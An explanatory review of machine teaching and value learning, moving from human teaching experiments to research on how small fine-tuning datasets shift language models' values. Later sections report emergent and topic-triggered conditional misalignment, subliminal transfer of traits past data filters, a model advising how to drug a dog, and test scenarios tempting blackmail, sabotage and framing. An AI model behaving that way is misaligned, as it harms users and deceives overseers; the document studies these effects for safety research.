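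An experiment with artificial dogs better isolates the effect of the teacher's assumptions, although its teachers used rewards and punishments instead of demonstrations. In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) analysed 305 people who each trained three dogs to walk home from any of four tiles. Each dog started next to the door, so the teacher had to lure it away before teaching it to come back. Teachers could see the dog's current preferences and had 40 steps to succeed.

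Four versions of the dog were Q-learners with different discount factors γ, and a fifth treated feedback as a direct comment on its last action. Chuang and colleagues prove that an optimal teacher needs the same expected number of steps for all five. A computed teacher succeeded every time, in 11 steps on average. People did much worse, and their success depended on which version they taught.

| Learner | Successful sessions | Steps when successful |
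|---|---|---|
| Q-learner, γ = 0 | 56% | 18.3 |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.1 | 51% | 18.9 |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.45 | 42% | 18.5 |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.9 | 28% | 17.2 |
| Feedback as comment | 35% | 17.6 |

People did best with the dog that learned only from immediate feedback (γ = 0). When a dog also takes future rewards into account, punishing a step can raise its estimate of that step, which few teachers would expect. Suppose the dog's estimate for a step to the left is 0, its best option on the next tile has a value of 0.5, and the teacher punishes the step with −0.3. At γ = 0.9 and the learning rate of 0.9 used in the experiment, the new estimate is 0.9 × (−0.3 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.135. At γ = 0, the estimate falls to −0.27.

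The dogs may not have been equally difficult for people to teach, because the proof lets the teacher give rewards of any size, while participants had a slider from −1 to 1. Even so, the pattern fits a teacher who expects feedback to affect only the action it follows.

Lack of effort explains less of the gap between human and optimal teaching. In a second experiment, Cakmak and Thomaz (2010) had 20 people teach "house" without instructions, and eight gave examples that identified it exactly. Ten of the 20 then taught "ice cream" after being asked to use as few examples and questions as possible. They took slightly longer over each step, but their mix of good and bad examples barely changed, and only two identified the concept. Some apparently stopped too early to be efficient. In Aboody and colleagues' study, all but two teachers gave more than the required minimum, which suggests they were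 not trying to save work.

The other ten received the optimal strategy. Seven followed the part about positive examples, but most had trouble with the negative ones, and only one person taught the concept in five examples. People understood that they should change a single relevant feature, but many then changed the same feature again to another value, which gave the robot no new information. In the faces experiment, 57 of the 80 people with step-by-step instructions reported no problems, although only 17 had taught optimally. Several of the others said they lost track of the original face or of the changes they had already shown. Part of the shortfall therefore comes from forgetting, which an interface that stores earlier examples could reduce.

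Working out an optimal lesson is also hard. Cakmak and Thomaz point out that even a theoretician who understood the learner could struggle to derive one. The benefit of guidance is therefore difficult to interpret, because instructions both correct the teacher's picture of the learner and save the teacher from working out the lesson.

A third possibility is that people repeat themselves in case the learner misses something. An optimal teaching set contains no redundant examples, so the learner has to notice every one. If a learner overlooks each example with a probability of 10%, it will notice all five examples in a lesson only 59% of the time. Giving each example twice, for ten in total, raises the chance of noticing all five to 95%. People used about ten examples to teach "house", but the extra ones were usually not copies of the essential ones. Three-quarters of the lessons left the rule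 ambiguous even for a robot that noticed every example. Caution may still explain why people avoid borderline examples, where a teacher is most likely to give the wrong label.

The best-supported of these explanations is that human teachers misjudge the learner. If so, the same lessons might suit a different learner quite well.

### When people have to perform the demonstration

Most human teachers have to carry out the demonstration well, a difficulty that Cakmak and Lopes's program removed. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) notes that people's demonstrations often follow several patterns and contain irregular noise. In its test on a simulated lunar lander, several standard imitation methods appeared unable to learn from human demonstrations at all. The paper's method clearly did better, averaged over three training runs. A teaching set computed for error-free trajectories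 would be of little use to a teacher who can't carry them out.

The number of demonstrations also does not measure the time and effort each one takes. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) therefore recorded how long its 26 participants spent demonstrating and how many of their attempts failed. A robot guided the teaching by requesting particular demonstrations. The participants later chose demonstrations for a similar task without guidance, to test whether they had become better teachers.

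### What a learner loses by expecting a teacher

If people choose informative demonstrations, a learner could gain by taking that choice into account, as BIO-IRL does. In the grass example, suppose the robot believes that a person would always cross the grass if it were allowed. When it sees them on the pavement, it concludes that grass is certainly forbidden. This is correct if the person is teaching. But a person who was just walking somewhere would take the pavement half the time even if grass were allowed, and the robot would then be certain of something false. A robot that doesn't expect teaching would still give a probability of 1/3 to grass being allowed.

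Milli and Dragan call a person literal if they simply pursue the reward and pedagogic if they try to inform a literal robot. A literal robot expects a literal person, and a pedagogic robot expects a pedagogic one. Let U(human, robot) be the payoff that the two share. Then

U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is the best response to a pedagogic person. The second holds because a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person. So for any task, a robot that wrongly assumes the person is teaching gets a payoff no better than one that wrongly assumes the person is just acting.

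Milli and Dragan infer that the literal robot is the safer choice. It is safer in the worst case, because its lower payoff is never below the pedagogic robot's lower payoff. But the theorem does not show how much each robot loses by making the wrong assumption. For example, the pedagogic robot could get 1.00 and the literal robot 0.60 when the person is teaching, while the pedagogic robot gets 0.54 and the literal robot 0.55 when the person is not. The literal robot would then do worse by 0.40 with people who teach and better by only 0.01 with people who don't. Which assumption is better on average depends on these differences and on how often people teach.

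The evidence from people favours the literal robot more than the theorem does. Milli and Dragan used the trajectories from Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment and had each robot guess which of the eight reward functions was correct. As the theorem implies, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were showing it. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were showing the task, though the difference was not significant. The pedagogic robot did better in simulations where people followed the pedagogic model exactly, so the model must have missed something about how people teach.

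Part of the answer is that not everyone who is asked to teach does so as the model assumes. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the people asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mix, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate in this simulation, so people must also depart from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan did not identify.

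Milli and Dragan found that a model mixing literal and pedagogic behaviour predicted people's trajectories far better than a model of either alone, but the robot inferred rewards no better with it. They also proved that one model can predict behaviour better than another and still be worse for inferring rewards.

In a version of their example, the robot sees one ambiguous behaviour three times, once from a person with reward 1 and twice from people with reward 2. Under the accurate model, both rewards produce this behaviour equally often, so the robot gives the true reward a probability of 1/2 each time, or 1/8 for all three. Under a less accurate model, reward 2 produces it twice as often, so the robot gives the true rewards probabilities of 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3, which multiply to 4/27, slightly more than 1/8. The second model does better because its error happens to match how often each reward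 occurs among the ambiguous cases.

BIO-IRL makes an even stronger assumption than the pedagogic robot, because it assumes the teacher will give the lesson SCOT would produce. Few of the unguided people on Cakmak and Lopes's maps came close to an optimal lesson, so high confidence in the teacher would be risky there. Assuming that the person is teaching can still help if the learner also allows for literal behaviour, as it did in Peltola and colleagues' word search. Milli and Dragan instead propose building robots that are easier for people to teach.

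## Would a short lesson suffice to convey human values?

If one demonstration can teach a robot to avoid grey cells, perhaps a few well-chosen ones could teach an AI system what people value. Some researchers hold parts of this view. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a robot learns a person's values more effectively when the person actively teaches it than when it only watches. Pope and Belrose, quoted in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, make the broader claim that "it will be easy to instill our values into an AI". Neither argues from the size of teaching sets. The argument below is a reconstruction of how someone could:

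1. The true values are among the hypotheses the learner considers.
2. The teacher can recognise or compute good examples.
3. The learner interprets the examples as the theory assumes.
4. The teaching set is small.
5. A learner that succeeds on the lesson also acts well in new situations.

### What four demonstrations can distinguish

The fourth premise seems the easiest to grant. A learner that follows a fixed rule draws one conclusion from each lesson, so it can't reach more conclusions than there are lessons. If a lesson is an ordered list of m demonstrations, each chosen from M possibilities, there are Mᵐ possible lessons, enough to distinguish at most that many value systems. Four demonstrations from a set of 1,000 could in principle distinguish 1,000⁴, or a trillion. Even if order doesn't count and no demonstration appears twice, the limit is about 41 billion.

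A teacher and learner could reach this limit with a prearranged code, but then the demonstrations wouldn't have to show anything about values. A learner that only rules out value systems would need each of the four demonstrations to eliminate 99.9% of those remaining. The best demonstration on the six-cell grid leaves 6% of the possible directions for the weights. Four demonstrations that each left 6% would reduce a trillion value systems to 13 million.

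Even at the limit, the lesson contains very little information. Picking one item out of a trillion takes about 40 bits, or five characters of plain text. That is enough to identify one entry in a list of a trillion descriptions that the learner already has, but too little to describe human values.

The length of the lesson therefore depends on which value systems the learner considers possible. Suppose a value system consists of 1,000 weights, each at one of ten levels. There are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ such systems, so some of them need at least 334 demonstrations from the same set of 1,000. If prior knowledge narrows the candidates to 1,000, one demonstration could be enough, and if it leaves only the true values, the learner needs none. A prior that makes some candidates more probable than others also affects the length. If a wrong candidate starts out a million times more probable than the true one, the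 demonstrations have to shift the odds between them by a factor of more than a million for the true one to become more probable.

A small teaching set is therefore poor evidence that values are easy to convey. The set may be small only because whoever chose the hypotheses and the prior had already supplied most of the information about those values.

### Where the hypotheses come from

In most experiments on teaching rewards, the designers kept the hypothesis class small by choosing a few features. The forum post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* estimates how many demonstrations would be needed with many features, using Abbeel and Ng's bound with γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence. The bound is about 20 billion demonstrations for 1,000 features and roughly 200 times lower for ten. The post concludes that people's values may be learnable only because they reduce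 to a few dimensions. The bound can't support this conclusion, because it covers the worst case with demonstrations that nobody selected for teaching, and far fewer might be enough.

Commenters on the post also discuss the finding that one or a few directions in a language model's internal activity can track how good or bad something is. One replies that such a direction works only because the model already understands goodness. A model may also have a single direction for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one number.

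In another forum discussion, *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, a contributor similarly says that specifying human values to someone who already has a snapshot of the internet takes much less information than specifying them from scratch. A learner that has absorbed much human writing may therefore need only a short lesson, but the writing was also needed to convey the values.

Some experimental evidence suggests that the right background knowledge helps. Wynn and Sucholutsky (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, had AI agents choose repeatedly among actions described in text, with rewards based on people's value judgments. Agents explored more safely and generalised better when their judgments of which actions were similar were closer to people's. This held for ten aspects of values, including fairness and honesty.

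The most serious objection to the first premise is that the learner may lack a feature that matters. Haug and colleagues showed that even perfect imitation can then lead to poor results. Brown and colleagues reply that robots can now detect when their features fail to explain what a person does, and ask for input about what is missing. That works only if the person's behaviour reveals the gap, which it doesn't for the learner that sees only grey on the six-cell grid.

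The forum post *but exactly how complex and fragile* suggests instead that values a machine has learned from data, even if somewhat wrong, would be much closer to human values than a list somebody wrote down. Leaving "consciousness is good" off a list is like forgetting to mention nostrils when describing a face, a mistake that a system trained on faces is unlikely to make. This is a reasonable answer for a learner that gets its features from broad data, but it doesn't help the learners in most reward-teaching experiments, whose features are a hand-written list.

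### Choosing the examples and interpreting them

The second premise is hard to satisfy because nobody can give the teaching algorithms the weights for human values. A teacher therefore has to recognise good examples by judging what the learner will infer from them, and few people did this well on Cakmak and Lopes's maps without guidance. Software could choose the examples instead, but people would have to answer enough questions about their preferences for it to work out what they value.

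The third premise requires the teacher and learner to agree on how to read the examples. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, both know the same prior over reward functions, and the best solution assumes that they can coordinate perfectly before the human sees the reward. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) points out that more than one arrangement may be stable. For example, if the human has two possible actions and the robot has two possible interpretations, either way of pairing actions with interpretations may work.

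The evidence on how people behave is mixed. In Milli and Dragan's analysis, a robot that expected teaching did no better than one that didn't, even with people who were trying to teach. But in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), people completed a shared task more successfully with a robot that expected teaching than with one that used ordinary IRL. One participant said she was "picking her ingredients to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible", whichever robot she worked with. Milli and Dragan warn that learning objectives from behaviour could replace the problem of specifying the objective with that of specifying the human, which may be just as hard.

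### Values or errors of reasoning?

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how hard that second problem is. The paper describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's biases and mistakes. The learner sees the resulting policy, p(R), but not R or p. The policy gives it far more information than a lesson would, since it specifies what the person would do in every state. But for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function.

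On the six-cell grid, for example, at least three explanations fit the teacher's behaviour:

- The teacher chooses the best policy, and the weights are −1 for white and −20 for grey.
- The teacher chooses the worst policy, and the weights are 1 for white and 20 for grey.
- The teacher follows this policy whatever the reward is, and both weights are zero.

A learner that believed the second explanation and tried to help would go to the grey cell and stay there forever. Starting from the top right corner, this gives a return of −181 under the teacher's true weights, the lowest possible. Observing the teacher in more environments can't separate the first two explanations, because reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an existing theorem to a learner that knows nothing about the planner. Whatever policy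 this learner adopts, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest loss that any policy could have under any reward function.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't favour the true pair over the reversed one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward, and the reversed pair needs only a slightly different program. They also argue that pairs like the third are close to the simplest possible, while a pair that people would accept as reasonable is much more complex. It would have to specify, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, affects what someone will pay for chocolate or for wine.

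The claim that a reasonable pair is far from the simplest is less secure, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. A reasonable account of a person is certainly complex, but so is human behaviour. The shortest program that produces the behaviour might compute it from something like the person's wants and ways of thinking, in which case a reasonable pair would also be close to the simplest. The argument about reversed pairs doesn't depend on this conjecture.

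Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to add "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People must share such assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is making a mistake. The Boltzmann model includes the assumption that people choose better actions more often, which is enough to exclude the reversed pair. It doesn't settle subtler cases, such as whether someone who keeps putting off exercise values rest or lacks self-control. A teacher could say which actions were mistakes, but speech is behaviour too, so the learner would need an assumption about when people mean what they say.

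### What one wrong demonstration does

A minimal lesson has no redundant demonstrations, so a single mistake can mislead the learner. On the six-cell grid, one demonstration from the top right corner is enough. If the teacher mistakenly crosses the grey cell in that demonstration instead of walking around it, a learner that assumes error-free demonstrations concludes that crossing is at least as good. With white's weight at −1, grey's weight must then be −2.539 or higher, which excludes the true weight of −20. The learner will cross the grey cell from that corner and earn 15.7 less reward than it would by walking around.

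Adding a correct demonstration from the same corner doesn't fix the error. The correct one requires a grey weight of −2.539 or lower and the wrong one requires −2.539 or higher, so the only weight left is −2.539, at which the two routes are tied. More demonstrations can make things worse for this learner, because each is another chance for a mistake.

A learner that allows for mistakes can recover from one, but the number of correct demonstrations it needs depends on the kind of mistake it expects. Suppose it considers only the two routes and grey weights of −2 and −20, and uses the Boltzmann model with β = 1. If grey's weight were −20, crossing would lose so much reward that the model gives it a probability of about one in 6.7 million. At −2, crossing is slightly better than walking around and has a probability of 62%. One mistaken crossing therefore shifts the odds toward −2 by a factor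 of about 4 million. A correct demonstration shifts them back by a factor of only 2.6, so it takes 16 to cancel the mistake. If the learner instead assumed a 5% chance of a mistake regardless of how much reward it loses, one correct demonstration would be enough.

The teacher can also repeat every demonstration and let the learner go by the majority. For example, a lesson might have 17 state-action pairs, about as many as SCOT chose on the 9-by-9 grids, and the teacher might have an independent 5% chance of getting each one wrong.

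| Times each pair appears | Length of the lesson | Chance that every majority is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 42% |
| 3 | 51 | 88% |
| 5 | 85 | 98% |

The number of copies needed of each pair grows only with the logarithm of the lesson's length, so repetition is practical even for long lessons if the errors are random. But if the teacher consistently misjudges a situation, the copies all contain the same error and make the learner more confident in the wrong answer. Many human errors are of this kind, as Armstrong and Mindermann emphasise.

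### From the lesson to new situations

Even an error-free lesson may not carry over to other environments. Larian and colleagues showed that unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward ambiguous in others. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* describes a related problem with RLHF. RLHF trains a chatbot to produce outputs that graders give a thumbs-up, but the graders would not necessarily approve of the system that produces them.

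In teaching theory terms, "do what people value" and "do what graders approve of" are two hypotheses that agree on every example graders judge correctly. To separate them, the teacher needs an example of an output that wins approval without deserving it. A grader who has been fooled can't provide that example, because they would label the output as good.

Values may also change after the lesson ends. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review, describes values as changing over time and depending heavily on context. It concludes that alignment needs regular monitoring throughout a system's life and doubts that any single mechanism can resolve all the issues. This counts against relying on one lesson, though each correction could still be short. Later corrections would also make early errors less serious. *but exactly how complex and fragile* suggests that people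 fear losing everything through a small error partly because they assume an AI system keeps its first values forever and takes over the world.

### Checking values with a few questions

Monitoring requires a way to check what a system has learned. Brown and colleagues ask how few questions, like those in a driving test, a person needs to verify that a robot shares their values. They call a robot aligned to within ε if, from any starting state, its policy gets at most ε less than the optimal policy under the human's reward. A teacher supplies both the examples and the answers, but in a test the robot has to supply the answers, and the same test should work for every robot.

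In one of their grids, where green is worth 50, white −1 and blue (water) −50, two questions are enough to verify any robot that meets their assumptions. One checks whether the robot prefers reaching the green goal to visiting more white cells, and the other checks whether it prefers white cells to blue ones. This is consistent with the counting bound. Two yes-or-no answers can distinguish only four value systems, but the tester only needs to know whether the robot's values are acceptable, not what they are.

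Brown and colleagues assume that the robot acts optimally for some reward function, and that this reward is linear in features it shares with the human. The first assumption lets the tester predict behaviour in situations the test doesn't include. Without it, no finite number of questions about the robot's actions can prove exact alignment, because a robot could answer them all correctly and act badly everywhere else. Ten questions, each with one right answer out of four, can still screen out most robots that act at random, since such a robot would pass only about once in a million attempts. A test based on preferences also requires honest answers, because a robot could pass by reporting the preferences the tester hoped for.

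They also state that a tester who can build environments and see the robot's whole policy in each can use just two to verify approximate alignment in every environment with the same states and reward. In every state but the best and the worst, the robot faces Amin and Singh's choice between staying and gambling. The odds are slightly too low to justify gambling in one environment and slightly better than necessary in the other. With 100 states, the tester checks 98 choices in each environment, or 196 in all.

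The proof does not account for a robot whose reward is the same in every state. Such a robot is indifferent between staying and gambling, so it could make every choice correctly by chance and then do anything elsewhere.

These results apply to people who know their own reward function. For those who don't, Brown and colleagues elicit preferences between pairs of trajectories, then reduce them to a short test. In a driving simulation with a simulated human, the best tests classified every reward function correctly. One of them had only six questions, but producing it required 100 answers from the simulated human. In a pilot study with preferences from real people, the test was 72% accurate.

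## What small datasets do to the values of language models

A large language model starts with far more background knowledge than the learners in most reward-teaching experiments. It acquires this knowledge in pretraining, by learning to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in vast amounts of text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller set of examples. Nobody can list all the value systems such a model could learn, so researchers have to measure how far a few examples will shift its values.

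### A thousand good answers

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen answers. On 300 new prompts, human raters judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and tended to prefer it to the answer of a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. In tests on a smaller model, better and more varied examples improved the answers, but using up to 16 times as much data did not. Adding 30 conversations to LIMA's 1,000 examples raised the share of excellent replies in dialogue from 45% to 76%.

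Zhou and colleagues explained this with the "superficial alignment hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and fine-tuning only teaches it which style or format to use with people.

LIMA is better evidence about style than about values. Only 13 of its training examples showed how to turn down a harmful request. The model answered 24 of 30 sensitive prompts safely, but only 6 of the 10 that had malicious intent. In one case it told a user how to drug a neighbour's barking dog.

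Later work supports the superficial alignment hypothesis only in part. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the superficial part of what models gain from alignment training and found that it did not account for the whole gain. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) suggests that reasoning ability is less superficial than earlier findings implied. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the hypothesis's original wording was too vague to settle such disputes because it never defined terms like "knowledge" and "capabilities".

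### Narrow lessons with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as teaching material. The result for teaching material suggests that the apparent reason for an answer affects what the model learns, as well as the answer's content.

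Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, extended the result to bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they produced 6,000 questions with both correct and incorrect answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned only when trained on the incorrect answers. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

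The bad car advice fits at least two hypotheses, "give bad advice about cars" and "give harmful answers in general". A version-space learner would keep both, but fine-tuning produces a single model. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) found that the general solution fits the training data better and is more stable. A model can learn the narrow solution only with an extra term in the training objective.

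Wang and colleagues' evidence suggests that the general disposition exists before fine-tuning. They found a direction in GPT-4o's internal activity that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned without fine-tuning, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed the misalignment. Fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples was enough to reverse the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Fine-tuning examples therefore seem to select a character the model could already produce, which takes much less information than describing a new one.

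### How few examples are enough?

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to looking for a small teaching set. The researchers trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on about 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Before this training, more than 95% of its answers to 44 test questions were aligned. Afterwards, about 45% were misaligned. A random 5% of the examples, or about 295, had roughly the same effect as all of them, but 1% did not.

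The amount of misalignment depended heavily on which examples the model was trained on. Paulo and colleagues estimated how much each example contributed to the misalignment, then trained new models on different selections. Models trained on 5% of the data had misalignment rates from 20% to 60%, depending on the selection. The most influential 1%, about 59 examples, recovered most of the full effect when the model saw them repeatedly, but the least influential 1% had hardly any effect. The best small selections produced more misalignment than the complete dataset. Ma and colleagues had found the same advantage of small selections over full datasets for simpler learners that follow a fixed rule.

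The most influential examples differed between models. For career and education advice, two models' rankings of the examples were sometimes negatively correlated, whereas rankings from repeated runs of one model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. A teacher would therefore need to choose examples to suit the model being taught.

None of the fine-tuning studies computes a teaching dimension. Paulo and colleagues scored examples individually and did not search for the smallest sufficient set. They also targeted a rate of bad answers to 44 questions, which many different sets of values could produce.

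However, small datasets do not always have such broad effects. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) produced the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. But when *Activation Oracles* (2025) used three of the same kinds of harmful advice, mixed with ordinary chat data, only one of six models became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18%. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that changing the format of the prompts, while keeping their content, can greatly change how much misalignment appears. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), stopping training early often let a model learn the narrow task without becoming misaligned. The outcome therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the examples.

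Harmless examples can also hide the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on 6,000 recipes, of which 10%, 20% or 30% were harmful fish recipes and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The models gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but they gave some when a question mentioned, for example, a fishing trip. The harmless recipes ruled out "be harmful everywhere" but not "be harmful when fish come up", and a model that learned the second rule would look well behaved on a test that never mentions fish. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that adding contrasting examples can even strengthen the effect of harmful ones.

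### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also acquire a preference from data that never mention it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model, for example, that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student is then more likely to name cats when asked for its favourite animal.

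In their own experiments, Nief and colleagues used 10,000 number lists per dataset. When they trained and tested the student with the same standard opening instructions, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 9% to as much as 50%. The share fell to 13% when they removed those instructions from the test. They concluded that the effect was a fragile by-product of LoRA, which trains a small addition to a model's weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

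Newer results contradict part of that conclusion. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, observed the effect when they trained all of a model's weights. They also showed that it can occur when the teacher and student have different base models, contrary to what Cloud and colleagues' results had suggested, although sharing one helps a great deal. When both were copies of the same small model, 97% of students ended with a stronger preference than any control student, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the two started from different random weights and were pretrained on their data in a different order, only 19% of students exceeded every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

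This resembles the secret codes between teacher and learner, except that here the two have made no agreement. A list of numbers is consistent with any favourite animal, so a version-space learner would learn nothing from it, just as it learns nothing from a starting state that stands for a reward. The teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it produces, though it doesn't choose them to convey that preference. Because the student's weights are similar to the teacher's, learning to produce the same numbers also moves the student toward the same preference.

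Some of the signal lies in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies but no connection to the prompt or to each other. In the small models, 40% to 92% of the effect remained, but in four larger ones only 5% to 36% did. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal.

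This channel can carry only some messages, whereas an agreed code could carry any. Nief and colleagues transmitted preferences for cats, eagles, owls and wolves, but failed with dolphins. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), which used paraphrased text instead of numbers, only two of five preferences transferred strongly. Those two still came through after aggressive filtering of the text, so inspecting the content of training data is not a sufficient safeguard.

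### Teaching the reasons

AI companies have tried to improve models' values with small datasets. At Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026, *Teaching Claude Why*) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios that tempt it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They compared several kinds of fine-tuning data.

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
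|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Claude resists temptation in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Claude advises users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row is the most striking, because about 10,000 demonstrations of the right action in nearly the same situation helped little. An action alone doesn't show why the model took it. The explanations make some reasons less plausible, much as an informative starting point does for a reward learner.

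Training on the advice in the last row worked even though the advice looked quite unlike the test. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each one to fit its constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have, and without that step the misalignment rate was 19%. Since Claude Sonnet 4 wrote these answers, it must already have been able to reason this way. The training made it do so more consistently, which again looks more like selecting an existing disposition than specifying a new one.

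Training on scenarios close to the test lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour in the test but not in a broader automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such scenarios, almost never used blackmail in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed in *Model Spec Midtraining* how a model's prior knowledge determines what it learns from examples. They gave two copies of a model different documents before fine-tuning. One set of documents attributed certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, to a liking for affordable things, and the other attributed them to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same examples of those preferences. The first copy came to prefer affordable art and transport, while the second expressed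 more pro-American political opinions.

The same method reduced misaligned actions in a simulated office from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. It reached a given result with 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples than fine-tuning alone. But so few examples were enough only because the method first trained the models on 41 million tokens of documents about the intended values.

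### Where the preparation fails

Such preparation doesn't always last. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) compared a model trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well with one trained on the same number about systems that behave badly. The two differed on questions close to those documents. After training in reasoning, they scored about the same on most realistic chat tests, and their average scores as agents did not differ significantly. The documents were fictional scenarios and did not explain a set of principles, which may be why the results differ from Anthropic's.

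Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested the method with explained principles. Their model's task was to assign crews to trading ships in an invented world. They trained it on 190 million tokens about a charter of fair rules, then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and minimising cost led to the same choice. When the two conflicted in later tests, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheaper crew reduced this to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

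The 164 examples were the only evidence in the fine-tuning data about which motive to follow, because the other 8,028 fit both. The 164 fit "minimise cost" but contradict "follow the charter", so an exact version-space learner would have dropped the charter after the first of them. For a teacher, this means that a few careless examples can undo a great deal of preparation, and that asking the model about its values may not reveal the damage.

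Baines and colleagues also left two of the charter's rules out of the fine-tuning examples, although the documents covered them. Models learned the demonstrated rules fully. For the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. In a second test, with an invented programming language, models used the undemonstrated rules less and less as fine-tuning went on. These invented rules come closer than bad advice or cheese to values a model doesn't already have. The models followed them reliably only when the fine-tuning examples demonstrated them.
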